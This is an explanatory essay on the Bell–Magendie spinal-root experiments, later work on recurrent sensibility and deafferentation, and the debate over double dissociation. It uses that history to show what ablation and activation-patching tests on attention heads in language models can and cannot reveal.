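# Cutting one pathway at a time: the Bell–Magendie experiment as a model for ablation tests in neural networks

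## Background: the spinal root experiment and the parts of a language model that can be cut

In an ablation test, a researcher disables one part of a system and observes which abilities suffer. Physiologists have run such tests on nerves and brains for two centuries, and researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now run them on language models. An early and unusually clear example is the Bell–Magendie experiment, named after the British anatomist Charles Bell and the French physiologist François Magendie. In 1822 Magendie cut the back roots of the spinal nerves in some animals, the front roots in others, and then both in the same animal. The animals lost feeling when he cut the back roots and movement when he cut the front roots.

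Researchers can test a neural network the same way, but the results can be harder to interpret. Each spinal root Magendie cut did mainly one job, and nothing else took over that job afterward. In a network, several parts may do the same job (redundancy), and one part may do many jobs (superposition). Either condition can make a clear result misleading, so it helps to understand the simpler case of the spinal roots first.

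### The spinal roots

A spinal nerve runs from the spinal cord to the skin and muscles of one region of the body. It joins the cord by two roots, a front (anterior) root and a back (posterior) root, which has a small swelling on it. A short way out from the cord, the roots merge inside one sheath, and the nerve then looks like a single string. John Shaw (1822), in *An Account of Some Experiments on the Nerves*, pointed out that cutting the trunk of a nerve to the hand destroys both feeling and movement. A surgeon can cut one root and spare the other only in the short stretch between the cord and the point where the roots merge.

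Physicians had known since antiquity that a patient can lose feeling in a limb but still move it, or the reverse. The Greek physician Galen explained this by supposing that two sets of nerves go to every part of the body. Anatomy alone could not show which fibres did what. In 1809 the writer Alexander Walker assigned sensation to the front roots and the will to the back roots, based on where he believed their fibres led in the brain, but he had them the wrong way round. An anonymous reviewer in *The Nervous System of the Human Body* (1840) remarked that Walker never tested the idea by experiment.

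Bell described his experiment in *Idea of a New Anatomy of the Brain*, a pamphlet he had printed for his friends in 1811 in only 100 copies. He was using the spinal cord and its roots to test parts of the brain indirectly, so his question differed slightly from the one that later made the roots famous. In *An Exposition of the Natural System of the Nerves of the Human Body*, he explained that he took the front of the cord to be continuous with the cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) and the back with the cerebellum (the smaller part behind and below it). He began by injuring the cord itself and found that damage to the front convulsed the animal more reliably than damage to the back, but he could hardly injure one portion without the other. He then tried the roots, and found that cutting the back roots did not convulse the muscles, whereas merely touching the front roots did.

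Bell learned something about movement from this, but he did not establish whether a limb could still feel after its back roots or its front roots were cut. Shaw, Bell's brother-in-law and chief assistant, explained that the operation caused so much pain that nobody could judge how much sensation the limb retained. Bell also disliked repeating such work on conscious animals, and after one or two trials he preferred animals that an assistant had stunned, which could twitch but could not show pain. Garrison-Morton, a bibliography of medical history, therefore credits the pamphlet with the first experimental work on the motor function of the front roots, but not on the sensory function of the back roots.

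Bell's evidence also came largely from stimulation. If the muscles convulse when an experimenter touches a root, activity in that root can drive them. But the animal might still be able to move without the root, because another path might also drive the muscles. To find out, the experimenter has to cut the root, wait, and see what the animal can no longer do.

### Magendie's three cuts

Magendie had tried and failed several times to cut the back roots, because opening the spine usually injured the cord. Then he obtained a litter of eight puppies, about six weeks old, in which he could lay bare the back half of the cord with one stroke of the knife. He lifted the back roots of the lumbar and sacral nerves, which supply the hind limb, and cut them with fine scissors on one side only. He left the cord alone, stitched the skin and watched for the effects.

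According to the account that Shaw translated, Magendie had no idea what to expect. At first he believed the leg was completely paralysed, because it lay still and did not respond to pricking or hard pinching. Soon, to his surprise, it began to move distinctly, although it still had no sensation. A second and a third experiment gave the same result. An observer who had stopped after the first few minutes would have recorded the loss of both movement and sensation, and missed that only sensation was lost.

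The front roots were much harder to reach because, from the surgeon's side, they lie behind the back roots. After two days' thought, Magendie tried to slide a narrow cataract knife past the back roots and along the inner face of the vertebrae. Every forward cut opened large veins, so he gave up the method. While trying it, he noticed that pulling on the membrane around the cord brought the front roots into view, in bundles, where they pierce the membrane. He cut them in a few seconds, again on one side. The leg went limp and motionless but clearly kept its feeling. Finally, he cut both sets of roots in one animal, and both feeling and movement vanished.

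| Condition | Movement of the limb | Feeling in the limb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cut (the limb on the other side) | Present | Present |
| Back roots cut | Present, after a short period of apparent paralysis | Lost |
| Front roots cut | Lost | Present |
| Both cut | Lost | Lost |

In this four-condition design, the experimenter measures two functions with nothing cut, with only A cut, with only B cut, and with both cut. Magendie operated on one side of the animal so that the untouched side could serve as the uncut condition in the top row. The middle rows, in which each cut harms one function and spares the other, form what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

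The table's entry for feeling after the front roots are cut is hard to obtain, because the leg can no longer pull away from a pinch. Magendie did not record how he recognised feeling in such a leg. Gerald Yeo, in the *Posterior Roots* section of *A Manual of Physiology*, gave the usual sign for a frog, which is that the animal moves its other leg when the paralysed one is pinched. The signal has reached the cord, and the response leaves by a path that the surgeon did not cut. The measure of one function has to work even when the other function is lost, because an experimenter who watched only the pinched leg would have seen no reaction and wrongly concluded that cutting the front roots abolishes feeling.

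Magendie's conclusion was more cautious than the version in the table. He wrote that the back roots belong "more particularly" to feeling and that the front roots seem "more especially" connected with movement. *La sensibilité récurrente des racines rachidiennes antérieures* (Yves Laporte, 1983), a history of the later experiments, calls this conclusion prudent. In a second note, published the same year as the first, Magendie reported some feeling in the front roots as well.

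Bell and his supporters claimed the discovery as his. James Bradley's *The anatomy theatre and the slaughterhouse* (2026) describes this as part of a long and largely successful campaign to claim discoveries Bell had not made. In an 1847 statement, reproduced in Whonamedit's *Bell-Magendie law*, Magendie acknowledged that Bell was the first to think of cutting the roots separately, but claimed for himself the proof that they have distinct functions.

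### Müller's frogs

Many physiologists, especially in Germany, still treated the idea that the front and back roots have different functions as a conjecture. The German physiologist Johannes Müller had tested it in 1824 and got inconsistent results. A new series on rabbits went no better because, according to *Analectic* (1834), a journal digest of his later paper, opening the spine was so difficult and painful that the rabbits' muscles often twitched when nobody had touched a root. Müller then switched to frogs, which have spines that are easy to open and stay lively after the operation. A frog's front and back roots also run separately for a considerable distance, so he could lift a back root on a needle without touching the front root.

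Müller's 1831 results matched Magendie's. When he cut the back roots to a frog's hind leg, the leg lost feeling but could still move, and when he cut the front roots, it lost movement but could still feel. Teachers have since repeated the demonstration many times in physiology courses. Müller held, in a passage that Today in Science History quotes, that a good experiment must give the same unequivocal result anywhere and at any time under identical conditions. The experiment met that standard in frogs but not in rabbits, though the hypothesis was the same.

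Müller also caught an error. When he put one pole of a battery on a back root and the other on a distant muscle, some muscles twitched slightly, as if the back root could cause movement. When he put both poles on the root, nothing moved. He concluded that in the first arrangement the root had merely conducted current, as any wet tissue would, to muscles he had not meant to stimulate.

### The parts of a transformer

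Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a text and score every possible continuation of it. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers often experiment on, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It is tiny by present standards, but its parts are the ones a reader needs to know for this report.

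For each token in the text the model holds a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector starts out as a code for the token and its position. Each of the model's 12 layers then computes updates from the vectors and adds them on. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. At any one position the vector that emerges at the end is simply a sum:

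final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

An attention head is the part that moves information from one position in the text to another. At each position, the head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and a position gets a large weight when a vector computed there (its "key") matches a vector computed at the current position (the "query"). The head then uses the weights to average a third vector (the "value") from each position, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

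A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a fixed curve that flattens most negative values to nearly zero, and multiplies the result by its own output vector. The layer sums these products and adds the total to the stream. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

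After the last layer the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A standard formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Researchers who want to know how well a model does on a narrow task often stop before that conversion and take the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of the right answer − logit of a chosen wrong answer

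The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. At 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at 3 the right answer is about 20 times as likely as the wrong one. Other tokens don't affect this ratio, which is useful when a sentence could continue in many acceptable ways.

### Cutting a head

Ablation in a neural network means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the present input, then observing what changes. A component is any part that a researcher can disable on its own, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of activation vectors. To measure the effect of ablating a head, the researcher runs the model on a set of prompts and records the logit difference. The researcher then runs the model on the same prompts again, but replaces the head's output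 with a fixed value, such as the average of that head's outputs over many unrelated texts. The later layers run as usual on the altered input, and the researcher records the new logit difference.

A head's output is a separate vector until the model adds it to the residual stream. Before then, a researcher can replace it without changing what the other heads in the layer contribute. This stage corresponds to the short stretch between the spinal cord and the junction, where an experimenter can cut one root and spare the other. Overwriting the residual stream itself would resemble cutting the nerve below the junction, which severs sensory and motor fibers together.

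An invented example shows how Magendie's table carries over. The first task is to complete a name. The prompt reads "Anna Reed met Paul Cole at the station. Later that day, Anna", and the score is the logit of "Reed" minus the logit of "Cole". The second task is to choose the form of a verb. The prompt reads "The keys to the old cabinet", and the score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose that head A copies forward the word that followed "Anna" the first time, and that head B carries the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase, past the singular "cabinet". The scores might then look like this:

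| Condition | Name task (logit difference) | Verb task (logit difference) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cut | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Head A cut | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Head B cut | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Both cut | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With nothing cut, the model gives "Reed" about 60 times the probability of "Cole". With head A cut, that advantage almost disappears, while the choice between "are" and "is" hardly changes. Cutting head B does the opposite, and cutting both removes both abilities. Magendie found the same pattern with movement and feeling, but he recorded only whether each was present or lost, while the entries here are numbers.

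In some respects, a network is easier to study than an animal. The ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next run starts from an intact model, whereas Magendie could not reattach a root. A researcher can therefore take all four measurements on the same model with the same prompts. Ablation also causes no period of shock like the one that at first made a puppy's leg look paralysed.

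The analogy is weaker when it comes to finding what to cut. Anyone who opened a spine could see two roots and where each joined the cord. Their functions were unknown, and Walker's guess about them was far wrong, but the places to cut were obvious. A transformer head also has a definite position, such as the fourth head of the sixth layer, but that position tells researchers almost nothing about the information passing through it. The counterpart of a nerve root is a route, a chain of components that carries information from input to output, and researchers have to find the route before they can cut it. Even the name task would probably need more than head A. In models that complete repeated phrases, an earlier head typically marks each position with the identity of the token before it, and a later head uses those marks to find the right word to copy.

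Such chains make ablations harder to interpret than Magendie's cuts. The front and back roots lie side by side, and Magendie could cut one without altering the signals that entered the other from the cord or the limb. Heads in different layers run in sequence. If head A is in an earlier layer than head B, ablating A changes the residual stream from which B computes its output, so some of the damage that a researcher attributes to A may come from the change in B's output.

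A language model also has far more candidates for cutting. Magendie chose between two kinds of root, while GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and about 680 million possible pairs of neurons. Commercial models are much larger.

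## How later experiments corrected the spinal root result

Magendie began correcting his own result. In his first note of 1822, he reported what animals lost when he cut a root. For a second note that year, he pinched, pricked and pulled the roots, or passed a current through them, and watched how the animals responded. According to Laporte, stimulating the back roots caused pain, as expected, but almost always made the muscles contract as well. Stimulating the front roots made the muscles contract, and sometimes the animal also reacted as if it felt something. Magendie concluded that neither feeling nor movement belongs exclusively to one set of roots.

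This was compatible with the cautious wording of Magendie's first note, but many readers thought he had changed his mind, which weakened his position in the priority dispute with Bell.

### Movement from the back roots

The contractions turned out to be reflexes, which the English physiologist Marshall Hall later studied. Flourens described the basic demonstration in *Circulation of the Nervous Fluid* (1859). If an experimenter cuts off an animal's head and pinches its foot, the foot still pulls away. A sensory nerve carries the signal to the spinal cord, where it passes to a motor nerve and makes the muscle contract. Magendie had stimulated back roots still joined to the cord, so the signal could enter through the back root and leave through the front one. Stimulating a back root can therefore make a muscle contract even if the root contains no motor fibres.

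An experimenter can block this detour by cutting the back root first and stimulating only the part still attached to the limb. When the physiologist William Bayliss did this in dogs, the blood vessels of the hind limb widened, according to the review *Antidromic vasodilatation and the migraine mechanism*. Bayliss showed that ordinary sensory fibres caused this by carrying signals away from the spinal cord, the reverse of their usual direction. Someone who cut the back roots and watched only for movement and feeling would have missed this effect. But the experiment showed what the fibres can do when stimulated from the wrong end, which may differ from what they usually do.

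So it is useful to test a part by stimulation as well as by removal. In a neural network, the nearest equivalent of stimulation is activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. With the invented prompt about Anna Reed and Paul Cole, a researcher could run the model on a version about "Anna Stone", save the output of head A, and insert it into the run about Anna Reed. If the score for "Stone" then rises, head A can steer the answer, which ablation alone would not establish.

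### Feeling in the front roots

The signs of pain from the front roots took longer to explain. Magendie returned to them in 1839 and showed his experiment to a visitor from Moscow, Kronenberg, who described it in *Experiments on the Motor and Sensitive Roots of the Nerves* (1840). Magendie exposed the lumbar roots of a dog, which whined each time he pinched a front root, though the back roots were more sensitive. He then cut through the front root. Pinching the end still attached to the cord caused no pain, but the dog cried out when he pinched the other end, which had lost its direct connection to the cord.

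If the front root carried sensation straight into the cord, the results should have been reversed. The signal had to be travelling outward along the front root and reaching the cord by another path. When Magendie cut the matching back root, the pain disappeared, so the signal must have been entering there. To find where the signal turned back, he cut the whole nerve about 9 and 13 millimetres beyond the point where the roots join, and the front root again lost its feeling. He eventually named this recurrent sensibility.

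| Cut made beforehand | Part pinched | Signs of pain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Front root | Yes |
| Front root | End attached to the cord | No |
| Front root | End attached to the nerve | Yes |
| Back root | Front root | No |
| Whole nerve, beyond the junction | Front root | No |
| Small slit in the angle where the roots meet | Front root | No |

The last row comes from Kronenberg's own experiments on rabbits. He made a slit about a millimetre long, left both roots whole, and concluded that the fibres turn back near the junction. Flourens concluded from Magendie's cuts that they turn back at the far ends of the nerves, much as blood passes from arteries to veins. Neither conclusion follows, because a cut that abolishes an effect shows only that the route passes through that spot, not how far it continues on the other side.

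Laporte and C. Hunt later traced some of the fibres in cats by applying electric shocks to severed back roots and recording faint signals in the front roots. The signals vanished when they cut the nerve right beside the ganglion, the swelling on the back root that contains the cell bodies of sensory fibres. When they cut it a few millimetres further out, some signals remained, so some of the fibres must turn back within that distance.

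Surgeons found the same effect in people. One patient, the neurophysiologist J. Hyde, agreed to let them stimulate her spinal roots during an operation for severe neck and arm pain. When they stimulated a back root, she felt something like a strong electric shock running down to her ring and little fingers. Stimulating the front root gave her a deep, dull ache in the shoulder muscles, which stopped when they numbed the back root. An 1845 review, *On the Functions of the Roots of the Spinal Nerves*, summarises J. W. Arnold's rival theory that the front roots carry both motor and sensory signals for the muscles, while the back roots serve the skin. Hyde's ache did seem to come from muscle, as Arnold's theory would predict, but the signal still needed the back root to reach the cord.

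Magendie found the loop by stimulating one part after cutting another, and the same test works in a network. If patching head A changes the answer, but ablating a later head removes that change, then A was acting through the later head. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, because each layer receives input only from earlier layers. But when the model generates a long answer, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. A researcher who ablates a head halfway through the answer might see no effect, because the text already contains the information that the head supplied.

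### How surgery hid the effect

After 1839 Magendie could no longer reproduce his finding of recurrent sensibility. The physiologist François-Achille Longet won a prize from the French Academy of Sciences for work denying that it existed. Claude Bernard, who had attended Magendie's lectures, could not find it either. According to Flint, in *Experiments on the Recurrent Sensibility of the Anterior Roots* (1861), Magendie finally gave up the claim.

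The operation was to blame. To reach the roots, these physiologists opened several vertebrae in an animal without anaesthetic, and it usually lost a lot of blood. Laporte describes the result as what doctors would now call surgical shock. The animal did not respond when an experimenter pinched a front root, or even when he cut its skin. It still responded to stimulation of a back root, probably because that root contains many more sensory fibres. Because shock removed the weaker response to stimulating the front roots but not the stronger response to stimulating the back roots, the front roots appeared to have no feeling at all.

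Bernard remembered that in 1839 Magendie's assistants had prepared the animals early and let them rest before the lecture. In 1846 he opened the spines of dogs and waited two or three hours before testing them. In vigorous, well-fed dogs, he now found recurrent sensibility every time. He also found that exhaustion or anaesthetics abolished feeling first in the front roots, then in the skin and other outlying parts, and last in the back roots. Feeling returned in the reverse order. Magendie advised exposing the cord on one side only, along one or two vertebrae, and waiting a few hours.

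Flint repeated the experiment in New Orleans, using ether during the surgery. One dog responded to pinches of both roots a day after the operation. Three hours later the front root was much less sensitive, and Flint suspected that his first test had exhausted it. A second dog cried out when he pinched the front root. After he cut the back root, he could crush the front one without any sign of pain.

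An anonymous reviewer of Bell's work, in *The Nervous System of the Human Body*, had argued in 1840 that such violent operations were unlikely to ever settle questions about sensation. Bernard was more optimistic. In his book on experimental medicine, he used the episode to illustrate that identical conditions do not produce contradictory results. If two experiments give contradictory results, the experimenter should look for a difference in how they were done.

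Here general damage hid a real effect, whereas researchers usually worry that it will make a part look more important than it is. Something similar could happen in a network if an ablation pushes later layers into unnatural activations, which may affect weak abilities before strong ones. Waiting will not help, because the network does not recover between runs. A researcher can ablate less, or compare the ablation with a control that removes other components and matches it in number, layer or severity. If the control removes the same weak ability, the loss of that ability is little evidence about the component under study.

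### Sensory fibres that enter by the front root

Recurrent fibres don't break the basic rule, because their signals still enter the cord through the back root. Laporte identifies one true exception, in which some very thin sensory fibres enter the cord through the front roots. These fibres lack the fatty sheath (myelin) that surrounds larger ones.

Two studies of cats suggested that the front roots could contain many sensory fibres. *Unmyelinated fibres in the sacral 3 and caudal 1 ventral roots* (1976) found that about 15% of the fibres in two front roots near the base of the tail were sensory, and concluded that the Bell–Magendie law did not describe those roots accurately. The companion study, *Receptive fields of unmyelinated ventral root afferent fibres* (1976), traced two thirds of the unmyelinated sensory fibres to the bladder, lower bowel and other pelvic organs, and the rest to skin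 and deep tissue. Many responded only to strong stimulation, so they may help to signal pain.

The 15% figure probably overstates the exception, since a sensory fibre in a front root need not enter the cord there. *Activation of dorsal horn cells by ventral root stimulation in the cat* (1985) found evidence consistent with three arrangements. Some fibres loop back and enter through the back root. Others come from the membrane covering the cord and take a short route through the front root to the ganglion. There may also be cells in the ganglion that send one branch into the cord through each root. Only these cells would be exceptions to the rule, and nobody knew how many there were.

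If some sensory fibres run straight into the cord through the front root, it is puzzling that Magendie caused no pain when he pinched the cord end of a cut front root. Laporte points out that modern researchers also struggle to produce reflexes by stimulating these fibres. A dog's cry may have been too coarse a measure to detect them.

The exception could matter to patients with chronic pain. Surgeons have long cut back roots to relieve such pain, but it often persists or comes back. Coggeshall (1979), in *Afferent fibers in the ventral root*, suggested that sensory fibres in the front roots might be one of many reasons. If so, removing the ganglion should work better, because that would destroy the sensory fibres in both roots. *Electrophysiological evidence for afferent nerve fibers* (2000) later confirmed that people have such fibres. During surgery on children with cerebral palsy, stimulating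 purely sensory nerves in the leg produced small signals in the front roots. The study did not determine what those signals do.

### Monkeys that stopped using an arm

In Magendie's puppies, a leg could still move after he cut its back roots. In 1895 the British physiologists Frederick Mott and Charles Sherrington performed the same kind of operation, now called deafferentation, on monkeys. Wallaschek's 1896 review of their paper (*Litteraturbericht*) reported, however, that the monkeys almost completely stopped moving the hand or foot, although movement was less impaired nearer the trunk. They never grasped with the affected hand during the four months of observation. Cutting a single root had no definite effect on movement, but cutting just the roots that supply the hand or foot did almost as much harm as cutting all of them.

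The motor pathway still worked. When Mott and Sherrington stimulated the brain's surface, the limb moved as easily as a normal one, sometimes in response to a weaker current. A struggling monkey could even move its fingers or toes. Mott and Sherrington concluded that the animal had lost the will to make the finer movements. Wallaschek objected that nobody can ask a monkey about its will, and that it might still have wanted to move but been unable to.

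Sherrington thought the operation had abolished purposeful movement by breaking the limb's reflexes. Early evidence against this came from the German physiologist Hermann Munk, who repeated the operation on many monkeys. According to a later literature review (*Literaturbericht*), he saw the same loss at first, but the monkeys soon began to use the arm that had no feeling again.

The American psychologist Edward Taub and his colleagues found two reliable ways to get monkeys to use a deafferented arm again (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014, *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*). They could restrain the good arm for about a week or train the affected arm in small, rewarded steps. The affected arm could feel nothing and its movements were clumsy, but the monkeys could pick things up between thumb and forefinger and point fairly accurately at a target. Most had gone more than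 six months without using the arm, and the operation had abolished its reflexes, so Sherrington's explanation could not be right. Taub's group also deafferented both arms in some monkeys, and these animals went back to using them, so deafferenting one arm could impair its everyday use more than deafferenting both.

*Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* (Taub, Mark and Uswatte, 2014) attributes the disuse to learning. Soon after surgery a monkey learns not to use the affected arm, and the habit persists because the good arm can do the work. If the experimenter restrains the good arm, the monkey has to use the affected one or become nearly helpless. Both reviews come from the group that proposed this explanation, but a separate study, *Greater Reduction in Contralesional Hand Use After Frontoparietal Than Frontal Motor Cortex*, found a similar pattern in macaques after damage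 to the motor cortex. Within weeks the monkeys could grasp food with the affected hand if they had to, yet they mostly used the other hand when they could choose.

A network with fixed weights cannot learn to avoid an ablated component, but its behaviour can still understate its abilities. After an ablation, a model might answer a question with "I don't know" but pick the right answer from a list of four. Scoring only its free answers would be like testing a monkey's impaired arm while leaving its good arm free. A researcher who wants to know whether the ability is gone should also remove the easy alternative, for example by making the model choose between specific answers.

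## What each combination of cuts can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher ablates one head in a language model, and the model gets worse at completing names. The model must have been using something the head supplied, at least on those prompts, but the head may not be specific to names. To learn more, the researcher has to test a second task or cut something else.

### One cut

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes how the psychologist Karl Lashley compared two habits in rats. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only if damage to the cortex hit the area striata. They lost a maze habit after equally large damage anywhere in the cortex, including the area striata. An experimenter who damaged only the area striata and tested only the maze would have seen a clear loss and might have concluded that this area stored the maze habit.

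It is easy to make the same mistake with parts of a network that many computations pass through. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing claims about neural networks, compares such a part to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line isn't specific to any one manufacturing process.

If the model fails at names but a second test shows that it still chooses verbs well, the ablation has not wrecked the whole model. Neuropsychologists call the loss of one function while another is spared a single dissociation. Even then, the lost task may just have been harder. Lashley found that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any place, seriously disturbed its performance in a complex maze, while destroying up to 50% did not affect its performance in a simpler one. That pattern can occur even if rats have no separate system for complex mazes.

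Chater and Ganis (1991) give an everyday example. Running and walking use the same parts of the body, but many people who walk normally can hardly run, because running demands more of those parts. The British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this kind of result a resource artefact in *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988). Two tasks draw on one system, and damage leaves it with enough capacity for the easier task but not the harder one. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

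Ablating an attention head in a language model could easily produce a resource artefact. Suppose that after the ablation, the model picks the wrong verb for "The keys to the old cabinet" but the right one for "The keys". The head may carry information across long phrases. But the result would be a resource artefact if the ablation degraded everything slightly and the model failed only on the longer phrase because it was already closer to failing there.

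### Two opposite cuts

Damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber pointed out that even if a patient could still do this by touch, both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight the more vulnerable. To rule this out, he wanted a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who could still tell things apart by sight but not by touch. If sight were merely more vulnerable, any damage severe enough to impair touch would also impair sight, so there could be no such patient. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

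Davies describes two patients who together form a double dissociation of memory. The patient known as HM, who had parts of both temporal lobes surgically removed, could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fit the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory, because HM could have lost only the later step. The patient known as KF had the opposite problem after a head injury. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Shallice about KF, he said such a case was theoretically impossible. Psychologists came to favour models that add a second route into long-term memory.

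KF's results alone were enough to cast doubt on the old single-route theory. A single dissociation can be strong evidence against a theory if it runs in the direction the theory rules out. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) makes the same point about models of reading. HM's results, by contrast, were consistent with a single route.

Shallice also found a gap in the usual definition of a double dissociation. If it means only that one patient does better on task 1 and another does better on task 2, a single damaged system can still produce it. Suppose that task 1 withstands light damage but collapses under severe damage, while task 2 declines steadily. The scores below are invented:

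| Damage to one shared system | Task 1 (% correct) | Task 2 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Light (patient A) | 95 | 70 |
| Severe (patient B) | 5 | 20 |

Patient A may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B better on task 2 than on task 1, even though A outperforms B on both. Damage to a single system could produce this pattern. To rule that out, A must beat B on task 1 and B must beat A on task 2. Damage to a single system cannot produce both results if more damage never improves either score.

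For ablations, this means comparing the two cuts one task at a time. The invented example with the name and verb tasks passes, because the name score is lower with head A cut than with head B cut, and the verb score is lower with head B cut. Because each comparison stays within one task, the researcher never has to decide whether a logit difference of 2.5 on verbs is better or worse than one of 4.0 on names.

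### Results that one process cannot produce

In 1988 the psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner worked out more generally which results rule out a single process, an argument Kadlec and van Rooij restate in *Beyond Existence*. Suppose the scores on both tasks depend on one quantity, such as the capacity left in a damaged system, and each score either only rises or only falls as that quantity grows. On a plot of one score against the other, all the results must then lie on a curve that only rises or only falls. The two scores therefore cannot move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Dunn and Kirsner called that mixed pattern a reversed association.

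The four-condition design can show two scores changing in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. In the invented example, both scores are lower with both heads cut than in the intact model. The name score is higher, and the verb score lower, with only head B cut than with only head A cut. Magendie's results have the same form, with movement and feeling as the two tasks.

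If an experimenter assumes that more capacity always helps both tasks, opposite changes in the two scores are enough to rule out a single process. That assumption is riskier for a language model than for an injured patient, because ablating some attention heads improves a model's score.

Dunn and Kirsner went further and claimed that a reversed association requires two processes that can vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. Suppose one process has strength *p* and the other has strength *q* = −*p*², so that *p* completely determines *q*. Suppose also that the score on task 1 is *p* + *q*, or *p* − *p*², and the score on task 2 is *q*. As *p* increases from 0, the score on task 1 rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls, while the score on task 2 falls throughout. The scores therefore move in opposite directions at first and in the same direction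 later. A reversed association can show that one process is not enough, but the two processes may still depend on each other, as two heads do when one receives the other's output.

### The dispute over double dissociation

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a brain area has a specific function. In 1968 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz replied that the conclusion does not follow logically, and others have since given many counterexamples.

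A double dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme even if the two tasks share almost all their machinery. Chater gives one of the simplest examples, in which one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another has the reverse pattern. These people do not have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Nearly all of the machinery is common to both, and the difference lies in a few chemical details.

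Chater's most useful example for ablation involves writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. Both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures their right hand can no longer write, but can pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair, but cannot reach the fruit. This is a perfect double dissociation between tasks that use the same two parts in a healthy person, and it arises entirely because each task has a substitute for a different part. If a score doesn't drop after an ablation, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component was unused, because another component may have taken over its role.

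The best-known counterexample from neural networks comes from *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995). Plaut damaged a small network, built with Shallice, that pronounced 40 written words by passing signals from letters to meaning and then from meaning to sound. Half of the words were concrete and half were abstract, and the concrete words had more features in their meanings. The units that represented meaning also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which pulled a rough pattern toward the nearest learned meaning.

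Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the scores of the two patients behind this work. The patient known as PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. One explanation was that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in different places. The network had no such division, but damage in different places still produced both patterns:

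| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those leading in from the letters | 53% | 25% |
| 70% of those from the meaning units to the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

These results pass Shallice's stricter test, because the network does better on concrete words after damage to the direct path than after damage to the clean-up units, and the reverse is true for abstract words. Both types of word use both parts, but to different degrees. Concrete words have richer meanings, so they get strong support from the clean-up units and can survive some loss of the direct path. Abstract words get less of that support and depend more on the direct path.

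Bullinaria objects that the disagreement is largely about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different work, and damaging them has different effects, so one should expect a double dissociation. That is right, and one can correctly conclude from the table that the two sets differ in function. But it would be wrong to label one "abstract words" and the other "concrete words", because those labels come from the experimenter's choice of tasks, while the actual difference is between a direct path and a correcting mechanism.

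Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the test in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. After damage to the connections from letters to meaning, the copies usually did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Random damage to a single set of connections could therefore produce opposite deficits. After damage to the connections among the meaning units, the copies did worse on concrete words in all but a few borderline cases.

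This is weaker evidence than Plaut's table. Malharin and colleagues compared the two types of word within each damaged copy, a comparison that Shallice showed to be unsafe, and among 100 copies some are likely to show the unusual pattern by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) explain the apparent double dissociations in their own single-route network the same way, as the two tails of a bell curve.

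Network size matters too. Bullinaria and Chater found that in small networks a single unit can have so much influence that removing it produces deficits in almost any direction, including double dissociations. As they added units, the double dissociations disappeared and only single ones remained, with regular items more robust than irregular ones. But Bullinaria later found that damage spread over a whole undivided network could still produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequent practice also protects an item.

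Interpretability researchers seldom cut heads at random, but they often search for pairs whose removal causes opposite deficits. GPT-2 small has thousands of pairs of heads, and some will show this pattern on a given set of prompts by luck. A researcher who finds a pair by searching should test it again on new prompts.

### What the defenders claim

Davies replies that neuropsychologists do not need the rule the critics are attacking. No scientific evidence logically entails the theory that explains it. Reaction times don't either, and researchers don't dismiss them for that reason. On this view, a double dissociation supports separate components when they explain it better than the alternatives do. Shallice had listed several alternatives in 1988. In one, two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field doubly dissociate, although the cells for both places belong to one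 continuous map.

The reply succeeds, but if a double dissociation is evidence to weigh, its strength depends on how thoroughly the experimenter has looked for other explanations. Memory researchers had a specific rival theory that KF's results contradicted. An interpretability researcher who reports two opposite deficits without considering any rival explanation has much weaker evidence.

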